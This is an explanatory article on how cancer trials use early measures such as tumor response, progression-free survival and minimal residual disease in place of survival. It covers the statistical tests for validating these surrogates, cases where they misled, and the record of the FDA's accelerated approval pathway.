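### How doctors date progression

Progression-free survival is the time until a patient's cancer progresses or the patient dies, whichever happens first. Under RECIST, doctors measure growth from the smallest sum of tumor diameters so far, and growth of at least 20% counts as progression. If the sum shrinks from 100 mm to 60 mm and then grows to 72 mm, the cancer has progressed, although the sum is still 28% smaller than before treatment. The sum must also grow by at least 5 mm, because a change from 10 mm to 12 mm could easily be a measurement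 error.

Doctors record progression if a new tumor appears, whatever happens to the others, or if the tumors they did not choose as targets unmistakably grow. If a patient's first brain scan, halfway through a trial, reveals metastases, that counts as progression even though the metastases may have been there all along.

The exact time when a cancer progresses is unknown, so trials usually record the date of the next scan. With scans every six weeks, that date is about three weeks late on average. This matters little if both groups in a trial are scanned on the same schedule. But suppose a toxic drug forces patients to postpone treatment, and their scans are postponed too, from week 6 to week 8. If tumors in both groups progress in week 5, the drug appears to have delayed progression by two weeks. Eisenhauer and colleagues therefore recommend scheduling scans by the calendar, regardless of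 delays in treatment.

The recorded date of progression can also depend on what the person measuring the scan hopes to see. If 72 mm counts as progression and 71 mm does not, a doctor who knows that the patient is taking the new drug may record the smaller number without intending to cheat. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally wants the scans checked by central reviewers who do not know which treatment each patient received, according to its *Clinical Trial Endpoints for the Approval of Cancer Drugs and Biologics* (2018).

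Central review can introduce a different bias. When a hospital doctor decides a cancer has progressed, the patient often stops receiving the trial's treatment and scans. If the central reviewers disagree, they have no later scan to examine. Statisticians then "censor" the patient, meaning they count the patient as progression-free up to the last scan and ignore what happened afterward. The calculation assumes this patient's later risk was the same as everyone else's, even though the doctor had just seen signs that the tumors were growing.

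Patients who drop out cause the same problem. Suppose 100 patients start a drug and the 20 sickest soon leave because of side effects. Of the 80 who stay, 40 are progression-free after six months, so the reported rate is 50%. If all 20 who left had progressed by then, the true rate would be 40%.

### The case for early measures

Overall survival has none of these problems, because the date of death is precise and does not depend on who reads a scan. The FDA considers it the most reliable endpoint. In the 1970s the agency usually approved cancer drugs based on response rate, but in the early 1980s it began to ask for longer survival or an improvement that patients could feel. When later drugs had larger effects on tumors, the FDA again accepted tumor measurements in many cases, sometimes for accelerated approval.

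The main argument for early measures is that they need fewer patients and less time. Consider an invented cancer that progresses after a median of 6 months on standard treatment and kills after a median of 12. A new drug delays both by three months. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, a trial with two equal groups needs roughly

$$d = \frac{4\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{(\ln h)^2}$$

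events, where $h$ is the event rate with the drug divided by the rate without it. If these rates are constant over time, $h$ is 6/9 for progression and 12/15 for death. The trial therefore needs about 190 patients to progress or about 630 to die. The table assumes that hospitals enroll 20 patients a month.

| Measure | What the trial has to detect | Patients | Time until the result |
|---|---|---|---|
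| Response rate, no control group | 20% of patients respond, instead of 5% | 27 | Under 6 months |
| Progression-free survival | 9 months instead of 6 | 240 | About 2 years |
| Overall survival | 15 months instead of 12 | 800 | About 4.5 years |

The survival trial needs so many more patients because three months is a smaller proportion of 12 months than of 6. The comparison assumes that delaying progression by three months also delays death by three months. If it does not, the smaller trial will quickly show whether the treatment delays progression, which matters less than whether it helps patients live longer.

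Early measures also avoid a problem with survival comparisons, which can miss a drug's benefit if patients in the control group later receive it. In the invented example, if control patients took the drug after their cancer progressed and also gained three months, both groups would live 15 months, and the trial would find no survival benefit even though the drug works. That result would still help a patient decide whether to take the drug first or save it for later.

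This happened with imatinib, a drug for chronic myeloid leukemia, a blood cancer marked by an abnormal chromosome. The IRIS trial randomly assigned 1,106 patients to imatinib or to an older combination of interferon and cytarabine. By 18 months, an estimated 76% of the imatinib group had no detectable cells with the abnormal chromosome in their bone marrow, compared with 14.5% of the other group. About two thirds of the patients on the older treatment switched to imatinib, typically within a year. Andreas Hochhaus and colleagues therefore focused on the patients who had started on imatinib when they published the ten-year results in 2017. Of those patients, 83% were still alive. The trial could no longer cleanly compare survival between the two groups, but its early results had correctly indicated that imatinib was a very good drug.

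Shrinkage also has the advantage over delayed progression that researchers can attribute it to the drug without a control group, as in the larotrectinib trials, because tumors rarely shrink on their own. Even a trial of 27 patients can therefore be informative. Researchers can't attribute stable disease to the drug this way because some tumors grow slowly anyway, and the FDA does not want sponsors to count it in the response rate.

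A smaller tumor is sometimes a benefit in itself. An article on CancerNetwork, a website for cancer doctors, calls shrinkage a logical endpoint because cancer causes illness and death mainly through the growing mass of tumor. A tumor that presses on a nerve may hurt less when it shrinks. The FDA notes that leukemia patients whose disease disappears have fewer infections, bleed less and need fewer transfusions. Delaying progression can also be a benefit in itself if it prevents new tumors in the brain or spine.

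Imatinib also had a high response rate against gastrointestinal stromal tumors, a rare cancer of the digestive tract that hardly responded to chemotherapy. In 2002, George Demetri and colleagues reported that tumors shrank enough to count as a response in 54% of 147 patients with advanced disease. In a 2008 follow-up, Charles Blanke and colleagues found a median survival of 57 months, while earlier patients had usually lived less than two years. The two groups were treated in different periods, but better scans and care are unlikely to explain so large a gap. The response rate correctly indicated that the drug worked, but patients whose tumors only stopped growing lived about as long as those whose tumors shrank, so the cut-off for a response did not separate the patients who benefited from those who did not.

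### What the measures leave out

A response rate does not show how long responses last. Two drugs could each shrink tumors in 40% of patients, one for three months and the other for three years. Researchers therefore report duration as well, though the definition of duration has changed. Suppose a patient's tumors meet the cut-off for a partial response in week 8 and progress in week 32. The response lasted 32 weeks under the WHO criteria, which count from the start of treatment, but 24 weeks under RECIST, which counts from when the cut-off was met.

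Researchers can also inflate the rate by leaving out patients who died early or stopped treatment because of side effects. Miller and colleagues warned against this in 1981, and RECIST requires trials to account for every patient.

Neither response nor progression-free survival measures side effects. A patient can be too weak from a drug to get out of bed and still count as a success by both standards. If a patient's health declines so much that treatment has to stop, but scans show no growth, RECIST classifies this as "symptomatic deterioration", a reason for stopping treatment, not as progression. A scan can also show growth in a patient who feels well and may not have symptoms for some time.

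Researchers could ask patients how they feel, and the FDA treats symptom relief as a benefit in itself, not a surrogate for one. But patients in most cancer trials know which treatment they are getting, which can influence their answers. Many have no symptoms at the start, so they can't report any relief. If patients feel worse, the cause may be the cancer or the drug. Researchers have had more success with events that patients feel and doctors can date. For cancer that has spread to bone, the FDA has approved drugs because they delayed fractures, pressure on the spinal cord, and the need for bone surgery or radiation.

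## Testing whether an early measure predicts longer life

Patients whose tumors shrink usually live longer than other patients, and doctors have often cited this to defend response rates. The difference in survival does not show that shrinking the tumors lengthened anyone's life. Suppose 100 patients take a drug that has no effect on how long they live. Half are robust and live 24 months, and half are frail and live 6 months. Tumors shrink in 20 of the robust patients and 5 of the frail ones, perhaps because robust patients can tolerate the full dose. The 25 responders then live 20.4 months on average, and the other 75 patients live 13.2 months.

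Patients also have to live long enough to respond. If the first scan is in week 8, everyone who dies earlier counts as a non-responder, which lowers that group's average survival. In 1983 James Anderson, Kevin Cain and Richard Gelber recommended measuring survival from a fixed time, such as week 8, and comparing only patients who are still alive then. This removes the bias from earlier deaths, but responders may still have been healthier to begin with.

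### Prentice's criteria

Randomized trials avoid both problems if researchers compare whole treatment groups instead of responders with non-responders. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, asked when such a comparison of an early measure would also answer the question about survival. Write $Z$ for the treatment a patient receives, $S$ for the surrogate and $T$ for the true endpoint, such as survival time. The symbol $f(T \mid Z)$ means the distribution of survival times among patients who receive treatment $Z$. Prentice's definition of a surrogate is then

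$$f(S \mid Z) = f(S) \iff f(T \mid Z) = f(T).$$

In words, the treatments affect the surrogate differently if and only if they affect survival differently. Checking this directly would take many trials. *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments* (Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues, 2000) lists four conditions that researchers have used instead.

| Condition | In symbols | If the surrogate is tumor response |
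|---|---|---|
| The treatment affects the surrogate | $f(S \mid Z) \neq f(S)$ | More tumors shrink with the new drug |
| The treatment affects the true endpoint | $f(T \mid Z) \neq f(T)$ | Patients live longer with the new drug |
| The surrogate predicts the true endpoint | $f(T \mid S) \neq f(T)$ | Responders live longer than non-responders |
| The surrogate captures the whole effect of the treatment | $f(T \mid S, Z) = f(T \mid S)$ | Responders live equally long on either drug, and so do non-responders |

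The usual defense of response rates establishes only that response predicts survival. The hardest condition for a surrogate to meet is that it must reflect the drug's whole effect on survival. Suppose 60% of responders and 30% of other patients are alive after two years, whichever drug they took. A new drug that raises the response rate from 20% to 40% would then raise two-year survival from 36% to 42%. But if its side effects kill 15% of the patients who would otherwise have been alive, survival falls to 51% among responders and 25.5% among the rest. Responders still live longer than other patients, but overall two-year survival is 35.7%, no better than the original 36%, despite the doubled response rate.

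Whether a measure meets this condition depends on which treatments a trial compares. Prentice gives the example of smoking as a surrogate for lung cancer. It could work in a trial of two educational programs, which prevent lung cancer by getting people to smoke less, but it would be useless in a trial of a pill that protects smokers' lungs.

He also examined "advanced" breast cancer as a surrogate for breast cancer death in screening trials. The category has to be broad enough that cancers outside it rarely kill, but narrow enough that women in it face the same risk of death whether or not they were screened. These requirements conflict. The main measure in NHS-Galleri, for example, was broad enough to include both stage III and stage IV, so it could not show a shift from one to the other.

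Prentice described himself as "somewhat pessimistic" about finding surrogates that met his standard. He cited a large heart disease trial that had lowered participants' blood pressure, cholesterol and smoking without the expected drop in deaths.

Other statisticians objected that the conditions were impractical. To show that a treatment affects survival, researchers have to run the long trial that the surrogate was supposed to replace. Proving that the surrogate captures the whole effect is even harder, because a small trial may find no remaining effect of treatment when it has too few patients to detect one.

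### Comparing effects across trials

In 1992 Laurence Freedman and colleagues proposed calculating what share of a treatment's effect the surrogate explains. Buyse and colleagues tried this on two large ovarian cancer trials, with time to progression as the surrogate for survival, and got 134%. The share exceeded 100% because the treatment's remaining effect was in the opposite direction after they adjusted for time to progression.

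Buyse and Molenberghs (1998), in *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments*, had suggested replacing the share with two other figures. One is the correlation between the surrogate and the true endpoint among patients on the same treatment. The other is the ratio of the treatment's effect on the true endpoint to its effect on the surrogate, which was 0.65 in the ovarian trials. But a single trial gives only one such ratio, and the ratio could be quite different in the next trial, so their 2000 article compared effects across many trials.

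The table shows invented results from six trials in each of two cancers. Each figure is the number of months a new drug added to the median.

| Trial | Delay in progression, both cancers | Survival gain, cancer A | Survival gain, cancer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 4 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

To plot the results, draw a dot for each trial, with the delay in progression on the horizontal axis and the survival gain on the vertical axis. The best-fitting line for cancer A is

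$$\text{survival gain} = -0.43 + 0.67 \times \text{delay},$$

so each additional month of delay goes with about 0.67 months of extra survival. The line for cancer B is almost the same, with a slope of 0.64, but its dots are much more scattered. $R^2$ measures how closely the dots follow the line:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{sum of squared vertical distances from the line}}{\text{sum of squared vertical distances from the average}}.$$

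$R^2$ is 1 − 0.49/8.38, or 0.94, for cancer A and 1 − 5.14/12.38, or 0.58, for cancer B. If $R^2$ were 1, researchers could use the line to predict the survival gain exactly from the delay, and if it were 0, knowing the delay would not help them predict the gain.

Suppose a new trial has measured only the delay in progression. The line for cancer A predicts some survival gain for any delay above 0.64 months, but the trial's actual gain could easily be smaller than predicted. *Surrogate threshold effect* (Burzykowski and Buyse, 2006) proposed a stricter test, the smallest effect on the surrogate (here, the delay) that predicts a nonzero effect on the true endpoint (survival). With a 95% prediction interval, this threshold is about 2.2 months for cancer A. At that delay, the line predicts a gain of about one month, and the interval runs from zero to about two. Cancer B has no threshold because,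 with six such scattered trials, even the slope of the line is too uncertain for any delay to predict a survival gain with confidence.

Buyse and colleagues applied the method to four trials in which 1,194 women with advanced ovarian cancer received two chemotherapy drugs, with or without a third. Four dots are too few to fit a useful line, so they split the two larger trials by hospital, which gave them 50 dots in all. The $R^2$ was 0.94. They also used the larger trials to predict the effect on survival in the two smaller ones. In one, with 274 patients, the third drug lengthened the typical time to progression by about 28%. The method predicted 19% longer survival, and the actual figure was 15%. In the other, it predicted 11%, and the actual figure was 3%. The margins of error on both predictions included no effect.

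They concluded that time to progression was a valid surrogate in advanced ovarian cancer, but the 0.94 probably overstates the relationship. Some hospitals had only a handful of patients. In a group of ten, one woman who does unusually well raises both averages, so the points line up partly because the same patients supply both numbers. All four trials also tested the same third drug. Using the surrogate would have saved little time anyway, because most patients died within a year of progression.

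In the same article, the researchers rejected a surrogate in a trial of interferon for an eye disease that gradually destroys vision. They tested whether the drug's effect on vision at six months predicted its effect on the same vision test at one year. Across 36 hospitals, the $R^2$ was 0.69, which they considered too low to rely on the earlier result.

### How a surrogate can mislead

In 1996 the biostatisticians Thomas Fleming and David DeMets described several ways a surrogate can fail. One is that the surrogate may not be on the causal path from the disease to death. For example, many tumors release a protein into the blood, and its level rises as they grow. A drug that stopped cells from releasing the protein would lower that level without affecting the tumor.

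The disease may also kill in more than one way. A drug might shrink tumors in the liver but fail to reach the brain, where other tumors keep growing. A surrogate can also miss a benefit if the drug works in a way the surrogate does not measure. In 2015, Hossein Borghaei and colleagues published a trial of 582 patients with advanced lung cancer. Patients on the immunotherapy nivolumab lived a median of 12.2 months, compared with 9.4 months on chemotherapy. Their median progression-free survival was shorter, at 2.3 months compared with 4.2, so judging nivolumab by that median would have meant rejecting a drug that helped people live longer.

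Finally, the drug may cause harm unrelated to the surrogate. The best-known example involves two heart drugs, encainide and flecainide, which the FDA had approved because they suppressed irregular heartbeats. Heart attack survivors who have frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, so the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether suppressing the extra beats prevented deaths.

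*Preliminary report* (1989) explains that every patient in CAST first tried one or more drugs, and only the 75% whose extra heartbeats were suppressed went on to the randomized comparison, so the surrogate had already improved in everyone the trial compared. The investigators stopped the encainide and flecainide part early, when 56 of 730 patients on the drugs and 22 of 725 on placebo had died.

The final count covered 1,498 patients, followed for an average of ten months. In total, 63 patients on the drugs and 26 on placebo died, including 43 and 16 from irregular heartbeats. Nonfatal problems, such as fainting and new heart attacks, were equally common in both groups, so tracking them would not have revealed the danger either. The investigators did not know why the drugs increased deaths.

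### Cancer drugs that delayed progression

Bevacizumab slows the growth of the blood vessels that feed tumors. In 2007 Kathy Miller and colleagues published a trial of 722 women with metastatic breast cancer who received the chemotherapy drug paclitaxel with or without bevacizumab. Bevacizumab doubled median progression-free survival, from 5.9 to 11.8 months. Median overall survival was 26.7 months with bevacizumab and 25.2 months without it, a difference that could be due to chance. In two later trials, bevacizumab delayed progression by only about one to three months.

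David Miles and colleagues pooled the three trials in 2013. Among 2,447 women, median progression-free survival was 9.2 months with bevacizumab and 6.7 without it, but median overall survival was nearly the same, at 26.7 and 26.4 months. The death rate with bevacizumab was 0.97 times the rate without it, with a confidence interval from 0.86 to 1.08. If the drug had also lengthened median overall survival by 2.5 months, the ratio would have been about 0.91, which is inside the interval. The trials therefore did not show that delaying progression helped women live longer, but they did not rule it out. The drug could also cause serious bleeding and high blood pressure. The FDA had approved it for breast cancer based on the first trial and later withdrew that approval.

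A survival benefit is hard to detect when patients live a long time after progression. In 2009 Kristine Broglio and Donald Berry simulated trials in which a drug delayed progression from 6 to 9 months and lengthened survival by the same amount. If patients lived for a median of 2 months after progression, a trial with a very clear result for progression had a more than 90% chance of also showing a significant survival benefit. If the median was 24 months, the chance was below 20%.

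This cannot explain the results of BELLINI, a trial in multiple myeloma, a cancer of antibody-producing cells in the bone marrow. Shaji Kumar and colleagues randomly assigned 291 patients whose disease had returned or resisted treatment to receive venetoclax (194 patients) or a placebo (97 patients) alongside two standard drugs. In their 2020 report, median progression-free survival was 22.4 months with venetoclax and 11.5 months with placebo. But 41 patients on venetoclax (21%) had died, compared with 11 on placebo (11%). Eight patients on venetoclax and none on placebo died of infections during treatment.

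Progression-free survival counts a death and a growing tumor equally. Venetoclax prevented so many progressions that the measure improved even though more patients died. With longer follow-up, the gap in deaths narrowed until it could have been due to chance, but no survival benefit appeared. Venetoclax worked much better in patients whose cancer cells had swapped material between chromosomes 11 and 14, so the overall result may combine a group it helped with a group it harmed.

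The evidence against PI3K inhibitors, which block a growth signal in white blood cells, built up over several trials. In 2016 Gilead stopped six trials of idelalisib after more patients died in the groups that received it, many of them from infections. Duvelisib, another PI3K inhibitor, delayed progression in a trial of 319 patients with chronic lymphocytic leukemia or a closely related lymphoma. Median progression-free survival was 13.3 months with duvelisib and 9.9 months with the antibody ofatumumab. But after about five years of follow-up, median overall survival was shorter with duvelisib, at 52.3 months compared with 63.3 months with ofatumumab.

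That difference could be due to chance, since the ratio of death rates was 1.09, with a confidence interval from 0.79 to 1.51. Some patients also switched from ofatumumab to duvelisib, which complicates the comparison. The FDA was concerned because survival looked worse in several trials of different PI3K inhibitors. In April 2022 its outside advisers voted 16 to 0, with one abstention, that future approvals of these drugs for blood cancers should be based on randomized trials. Earlier approvals had often relied on response rates in trials without a control group, and such trials could not have revealed extra deaths.

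### How well surrogates track survival in cancer trials

Reviews of many trials suggest that these drugs are not unlucky exceptions. In 2015 Vinay Prasad and colleagues collected 65 published correlations between a treatment's effect on a surrogate and its effect on survival in cancer trials. They classed 52% as low (0.7 or less, or an $R^2$ of at most 0.49), 25% as medium and 23% as high. Alyson Haslam and colleagues reached much the same conclusion in a larger review in 2019.

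The FDA had access to the data behind its own decisions, and in 2015 Gideon Blumenthal and colleagues at the agency analyzed 14 trials with 12,567 patients who had advanced lung cancer. A treatment's effect on response rate predicted its effect on progression-free survival very well, with an $R^2$ of 0.89. But both measures predicted its effect on overall survival poorly, with an $R^2$ of 0.09 for response rate and 0.08 for progression-free survival. Patients whose tumors shrank did live longer than the others, which is the usual defense of response rates, but the defense is inadequate because a treatment that shrank tumors in more patients did not reliably extend survival more.

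Oba, Paoletti and colleagues (2020) cite a 2013 analysis of 20 stomach cancer trials with 4,069 patients. It found only a moderate correlation ($R^2$ = 0.61) between treatment effects on progression-free survival and on overall survival. A drug would have had to cut the rate of progression or death by 44% before researchers could predict any survival benefit, and few cancer drugs achieve a reduction that large.

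Delaying progression may still help patients despite the low correlations. Patients in the control group often switch to the new drug, and later treatments can hide its benefit, as happened with imatinib. Blumenthal and colleagues gave both explanations for their result. Even so, a doctor who knows only that a drug delays progression has little basis for telling a patient that it will lengthen life.

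### Minimal residual disease in myeloma

In multiple myeloma, regulators accepted minimal residual disease (MRD) as a new surrogate after researchers tested it across trials. MRD is the cancer that remains after treatment seems to have worked. Doctors call a patient MRD-negative if a test that can find one cancer cell among 100,000 normal bone marrow cells finds none.

Myeloma researchers needed a new measure because treatment had improved. The FDA's *Minimal Residual Disease and Complete Response in Multiple Myeloma* (2026) notes that new treatments produce a response in more than 90% of newly diagnosed patients and in more than 60% to 70% of those whose disease has returned or resisted treatment. A trial might need an impractical number of patients to show that a better drug raises the rate further. Survival also takes a long time to measure, because newly diagnosed patients now live a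 median of 7 to 10 years.

Several groups pooled trials to test whether MRD could serve as a surrogate endpoint. Ola Landgren and colleagues published one of the main analyses in 2024, covering eight trials and 4,907 newly diagnosed patients. The $R^2$ between a treatment's effect on MRD after a year and its effect on progression-free survival was 0.67 by one statistical method and 0.84 by another. The lower figure is close to the 0.69 that Buyse and colleagues had considered too low for the eye test. Progression-free survival is also a surrogate for longer life.

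Landgren and colleagues had only four trials of patients whose myeloma had returned or resisted treatment. They reported a strong association, among individual patients, between becoming MRD-negative and going longer without progression. This is the same kind of evidence as "patients whose tumors shrink live longer", and it has the same weakness.

On April 12, 2024, the FDA's advisers nevertheless voted unanimously to support using MRD for accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug while later trials check its benefit. The law requires only that the surrogate be "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. MRD arguably meets that standard in newly diagnosed patients, although nobody has shown that it meets Prentice's standard.

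The FDA's draft guidance of January 2026 sets limits on the use of MRD. The agency prefers randomized trials and recommends continuing the same trial until researchers can measure progression-free or overall survival. It says researchers should count all patients in the trial, including those with missing test results, and track deaths as a safety measure. It also says there are too few data to use MRD in trials of maintenance treatment or of the early conditions that can precede myeloma.

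Tracking deaths matters because MRD alone would not have revealed the problem with venetoclax. The drug looked very effective by that measure in BELLINI, where 13% of patients taking it became MRD-negative, compared with 1% on placebo.

Another trial, CEPHEUS, has so far supported MRD as an early measure. It tested adding daratumumab, an antibody against myeloma cells, to a standard three-drug treatment in 395 newly diagnosed patients, and the FDA approved the combination in January 2026. Fierce Pharma's *J&J sharpens Darzalex's edge with quadruplet FDA nod* reports that 42.6% of patients on four drugs stayed MRD-negative for more than a year, compared with 25.3% on three. The fourth drug also reduced the risk of progression or death by 40%, but the survival data were not yet mature after almost five years. Memorial Sloan Kettering's *Quadruplet Therapy Significantly Improved Outcomes in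 Transplant-Ineligible Myeloma* reports that more patients on four drugs died from adverse events, which it attributes to COVID-19 and to nearly two more years on treatment.

In August 2026 the regulator went further and approved a new drug, iberdomide, for myeloma that had returned or resisted treatment. According to the FDA (2026), 41% of patients on a combination with iberdomide had an MRD-negative complete response, compared with 21% on a standard combination. epocrates' *FDA clears first CELMoD therapy for multiple myeloma* (2026) describes this as the first approval in relapsed or resistant myeloma based on that measure. The trial has not yet reported whether iberdomide delays progression. Iberdomide may well help patients live longer, but the approval relied on MRD in the patients for whom the evidence across trials was weakest.

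### Disease, drug class and period

A surrogate that works in one disease may fail in another because patients die in different ways and live for different lengths of time after progression. Patients with advanced ovarian cancer usually died within a year of progression, which left little time for anything else to affect survival. Women in the breast cancer trials of bevacizumab typically lived well over a year after progression, long enough to try several other drugs.

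The class of drug matters because each class can help or harm patients in ways the surrogate does not capture. Trials of chemotherapy could not have shown how nivolumab would affect progression and survival. Similarly, the pooled analyses of MRD included no trials of CAR T-cell therapies, which use a patient's own immune cells, genetically modified to attack the myeloma. The FDA therefore says it does not know whether the results apply to these therapies.

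A surrogate can also become less reliable over time, as seems to have happened in advanced colorectal cancer. In 2007 Buyse and colleagues analyzed ten trials of older chemotherapy and found a correlation of 0.99 between effects on progression-free and overall survival. In 2015 Qian Shi and colleagues repeated the analysis with 22 newer trials and 16,762 patients, and found an $R^2$ of only about 0.5. Patients in the newer trials had more treatments available after progression, so delaying progression with the first treatment had less effect on how long they lived.

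However, the 2007 correlation fell to 0.74 without one highly influential trial. Squaring that gives an $R^2$ of 0.55, close to the later result, so the relationship may always have been weaker than it looked. Either way, a company that relied on the 2007 analysis to plan a trial in 2015 would have been too confident.

Companies and researchers want to use a validated surrogate as widely as they can. *Commenters seek clarity, expansion of multiple myeloma accelerated approval draft guidance* (Craven, 2026) reports that some commenters want the FDA's draft, which applies only to myeloma, to cover other blood cancers. But the myeloma trials cannot show whether a drug that clears leukemia cells from the bone marrow will also help leukemia patients live longer. Finding out would require separate randomized trials in leukemia, with enough follow-up to count deaths.

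## Acting on an early measure while the real answer is awaited

If regulators wait for proof that a drug lengthens life, some patients it would have helped will die before they can get it, but if regulators act on an early measure, some patients will take a toxic drug that does nothing for them. The FDA's compromise is accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug based on an early measure, called a surrogate, while the company finds out whether patients benefit.

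### Approval on condition

The FDA created the accelerated approval pathway in 1992 in response to the AIDS crisis, when patients could not wait for long trials to finish. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) traces its history for the Institute for Clinical and Economic Review (ICER), which assesses whether drugs are worth their prices. A drug qualifies if it treats a serious condition and affects a surrogate measure that is "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit". For regular approval, a company has to show the benefit directly or use a surrogate that researchers have already studied extensively.

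"Reasonably likely" has no numerical threshold, such as a minimum $R^2$. The FDA also considers how severe and rare the disease is and whether patients have other treatments, so the same evidence may be enough for one cancer but not another.

In return, the company has to run a confirmatory trial, usually a randomized one. If the trial verifies the benefit, the FDA converts the approval to a regular one. The FDA can withdraw the approval if the trial fails or if the company does not pursue it with "due diligence". FDA Law Blog's *When is a confirmatory trial underway or conducted with due diligence enough* (2025) notes that the power to withdraw for lack of due diligence dates from the original rule. Each approval covers one "indication", meaning a particular use of a drug, so a drug can lose its approval for breast cancer and stay on sale for colorectal cancer.

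The initial evidence is usually thin. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* (Tibau, Cliff and colleagues, 2025) examined 133 cancer indications that the FDA granted accelerated approval between 1992 and 2022 and later converted to regular approval or withdrew. The supporting trials had a median of 130 patients. About two thirds of the trials had no control group, and 84% used response rate as the main measure.

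### Bevacizumab from approval to withdrawal

The FDA granted and then withdrew approval of bevacizumab for metastatic breast cancer in less than four years. It gave the drug accelerated approval for this use in 2008 because it had delayed progression in one trial. Later trials were less encouraging, and in late 2010 the agency announced that it would seek to withdraw the approval. The manufacturer, Genentech, appealed, but after public hearings the FDA's commissioner, Margaret Hamburg, withdrew the approval in late 2011.

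Many of the people Kaltenboeck and colleagues interviewed cited this as a case where the pathway worked as intended. That seems fair, since better trials tested the early result and the FDA acted on their findings. But the appeal kept the indication in place for 11 months after the agency had concluded that it should be withdrawn.

Companies have contested only two other withdrawals. Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, stayed on the market for 30 months after the FDA proposed to withdraw it. The process took seven months for Pepaxto, a myeloma drug, under a faster procedure that Congress created in 2022.

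### When the confirmatory trial has to start

Pralatrexate shows how long confirmation can take when no confirmatory trial is running at approval. The FDA granted it accelerated approval in 2009 for a rare lymphoma. Doctors then began prescribing it routinely, which made it hard to recruit patients for a trial in which they might not receive it. The company also failed to settle on a dose for combining it with other drugs. In 2019 the drug got a new owner, which expects to finish a confirmatory trial in 2030, 21 years after the approval.

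In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA the power to require that a confirmatory trial be underway before approval, or start within a set time afterward. Companies must now report on their trials about every 180 days instead of once a year. Under the law the FDA "may" require an early start but doesn't have to, so the law's effect depends largely on how the agency uses this power.

FDA's *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025), a draft guidance, says the agency generally intends to require that a confirmatory trial be underway before it grants accelerated approval. A trial counts as underway if it has a realistic completion date, if the company's progress and plans make timely completion likely, and if it has begun to enroll patients. The FDA may require full enrollment before approval if recruitment would be especially hard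 once the drug is on sale. It may make exceptions for some rare diseases. Citeline's *Accelerated Approval* reports that Richard Pazdur, who led the agency's cancer center, went further, saying he would refuse accelerated approval without an ongoing trial even if the drug appeared safe and effective. The guidance was still a draft in May 2026.

A company can also use one randomized trial for both steps, as the FDA recommends for myeloma.

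### How many drugs proved their worth

*Accelerated Approval in Oncology* (Mezher, 2018) summarizes the FDA's own published account of the pathway from that year. Companies had completed the required studies for 55% of cancer indications, in a median of 3.4 years, and the agency considered the program a success.

Academic researchers have since asked how many of the drugs helped patients live longer or better. *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and colleagues, 2024) followed accelerated approvals from 2013 onward. *Assessing outcomes emerging after conversion to regular approval for cancer drug indications* (Tibau, Romano and colleagues, 2025) looked only at drugs that the FDA had converted to regular approval. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) examined nearly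 all accelerated approvals of cancer drugs from 2012 to 2020.

| Study | Years of accelerated approval | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA review, reported by Mezher | 1992 to May 2017 | 93 indications | 55% confirmed by the FDA's standard, 5% withdrawn, 40% unresolved |
| Liu and colleagues | 2013 to 2017 | 46 indications followed for over five years | 43% improved survival or quality of life, 41% did neither, 15% had no results yet |
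| Liu and colleagues | 2013 to 2023 | 48 converted indications, out of 129 approved | 40% converted because of longer survival |
| Tibau and colleagues | 1992 to 2021 | 77 confirmatory trials of converted indications | 32% showed longer survival at conversion |
| Naci and colleagues | 2012 to 2020 | 90 indications | 30% improved survival, 33% did not, 37% unknown |

The FDA's figure is the highest because its standard was the easiest to meet. A drug counted as confirmed if the agency accepted the company's follow-up study, and only 29% of those studies used overall survival as their endpoint.

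The share of indications with improved survival also depends on which ones are counted. In the data of Naci and colleagues, survival had improved in 27 of 90 indications (30%), and in 25 of the 51 that the FDA converted (49%). The second figure leaves out drugs that failed or were still awaiting an answer. The first includes 33 indications whose result is unknown, which is not the same as failure. Without those 33, the share is 27 of 57 (47%). By each of these counts, fewer than half of the drugs had been shown to lengthen life.

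The FDA's 5% withdrawal rate also looks low compared with the 22% for the 46 indications that Liu and colleagues followed. In 2017, 40% of the approvals were still unresolved, and withdrawals were rare. Kaltenboeck and colleagues report that the FDA withdrew six cancer indications between 1999 and 2021 and has withdrawn 25 since.

### What patients gained by not waiting

Accelerated approval can be worthwhile even if its success rate is low, because one very good drug can outweigh many failures. It gets drugs to patients about three years sooner. Imatinib was an early drug approved this way. Pembrolizumab received accelerated approval for advanced melanoma in 2014 and regular approval a year later, and it has greatly improved ten-year survival.

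Naci and colleagues estimated the total of these gains for patients on Medicare, the US government's insurance program for people aged 65 and over. They first estimated how many people had received each drug between its accelerated approval and the FDA's final decision, or the end of 2020 if the FDA had not decided by then. They then used trial results to model how much longer those patients lived, up to the end of 2022, than they would have on the older treatment.

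The 178,708 patients gained an estimated 76,164 years of life, or about five months each. But 41 of the 90 indications produced no gain, and only three produced 68% of the total. These were nivolumab for melanoma, and one lung cancer indication each for pembrolizumab and pemetrexed. The 31,245 patients who took breast cancer drugs gained about 19 days on average.

Early access cost Medicare an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 per year of life gained. American drug-value analysts often consider $100,000 to $150,000 per healthy year reasonable. Each year of life gained cost about $26,000 for melanoma drugs and $4.5 million for breast cancer drugs.

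The totals are rough. The model included survival differences that could have been due to chance, which probably inflates the gains, but it counted no gains from drugs without survival data and none after 2022. It also left out side effects and quality of life.

An industry-funded study found a much larger total gain of 263,000 years of life. Naci and colleagues object that it left out 47% of eligible indications and relied partly on nonrandomized studies. But it covered 911,000 patients, so the average gain was about three and a half months per patient, less than Naci and colleagues found. Most of the difference between the two totals therefore comes from the number of patients.

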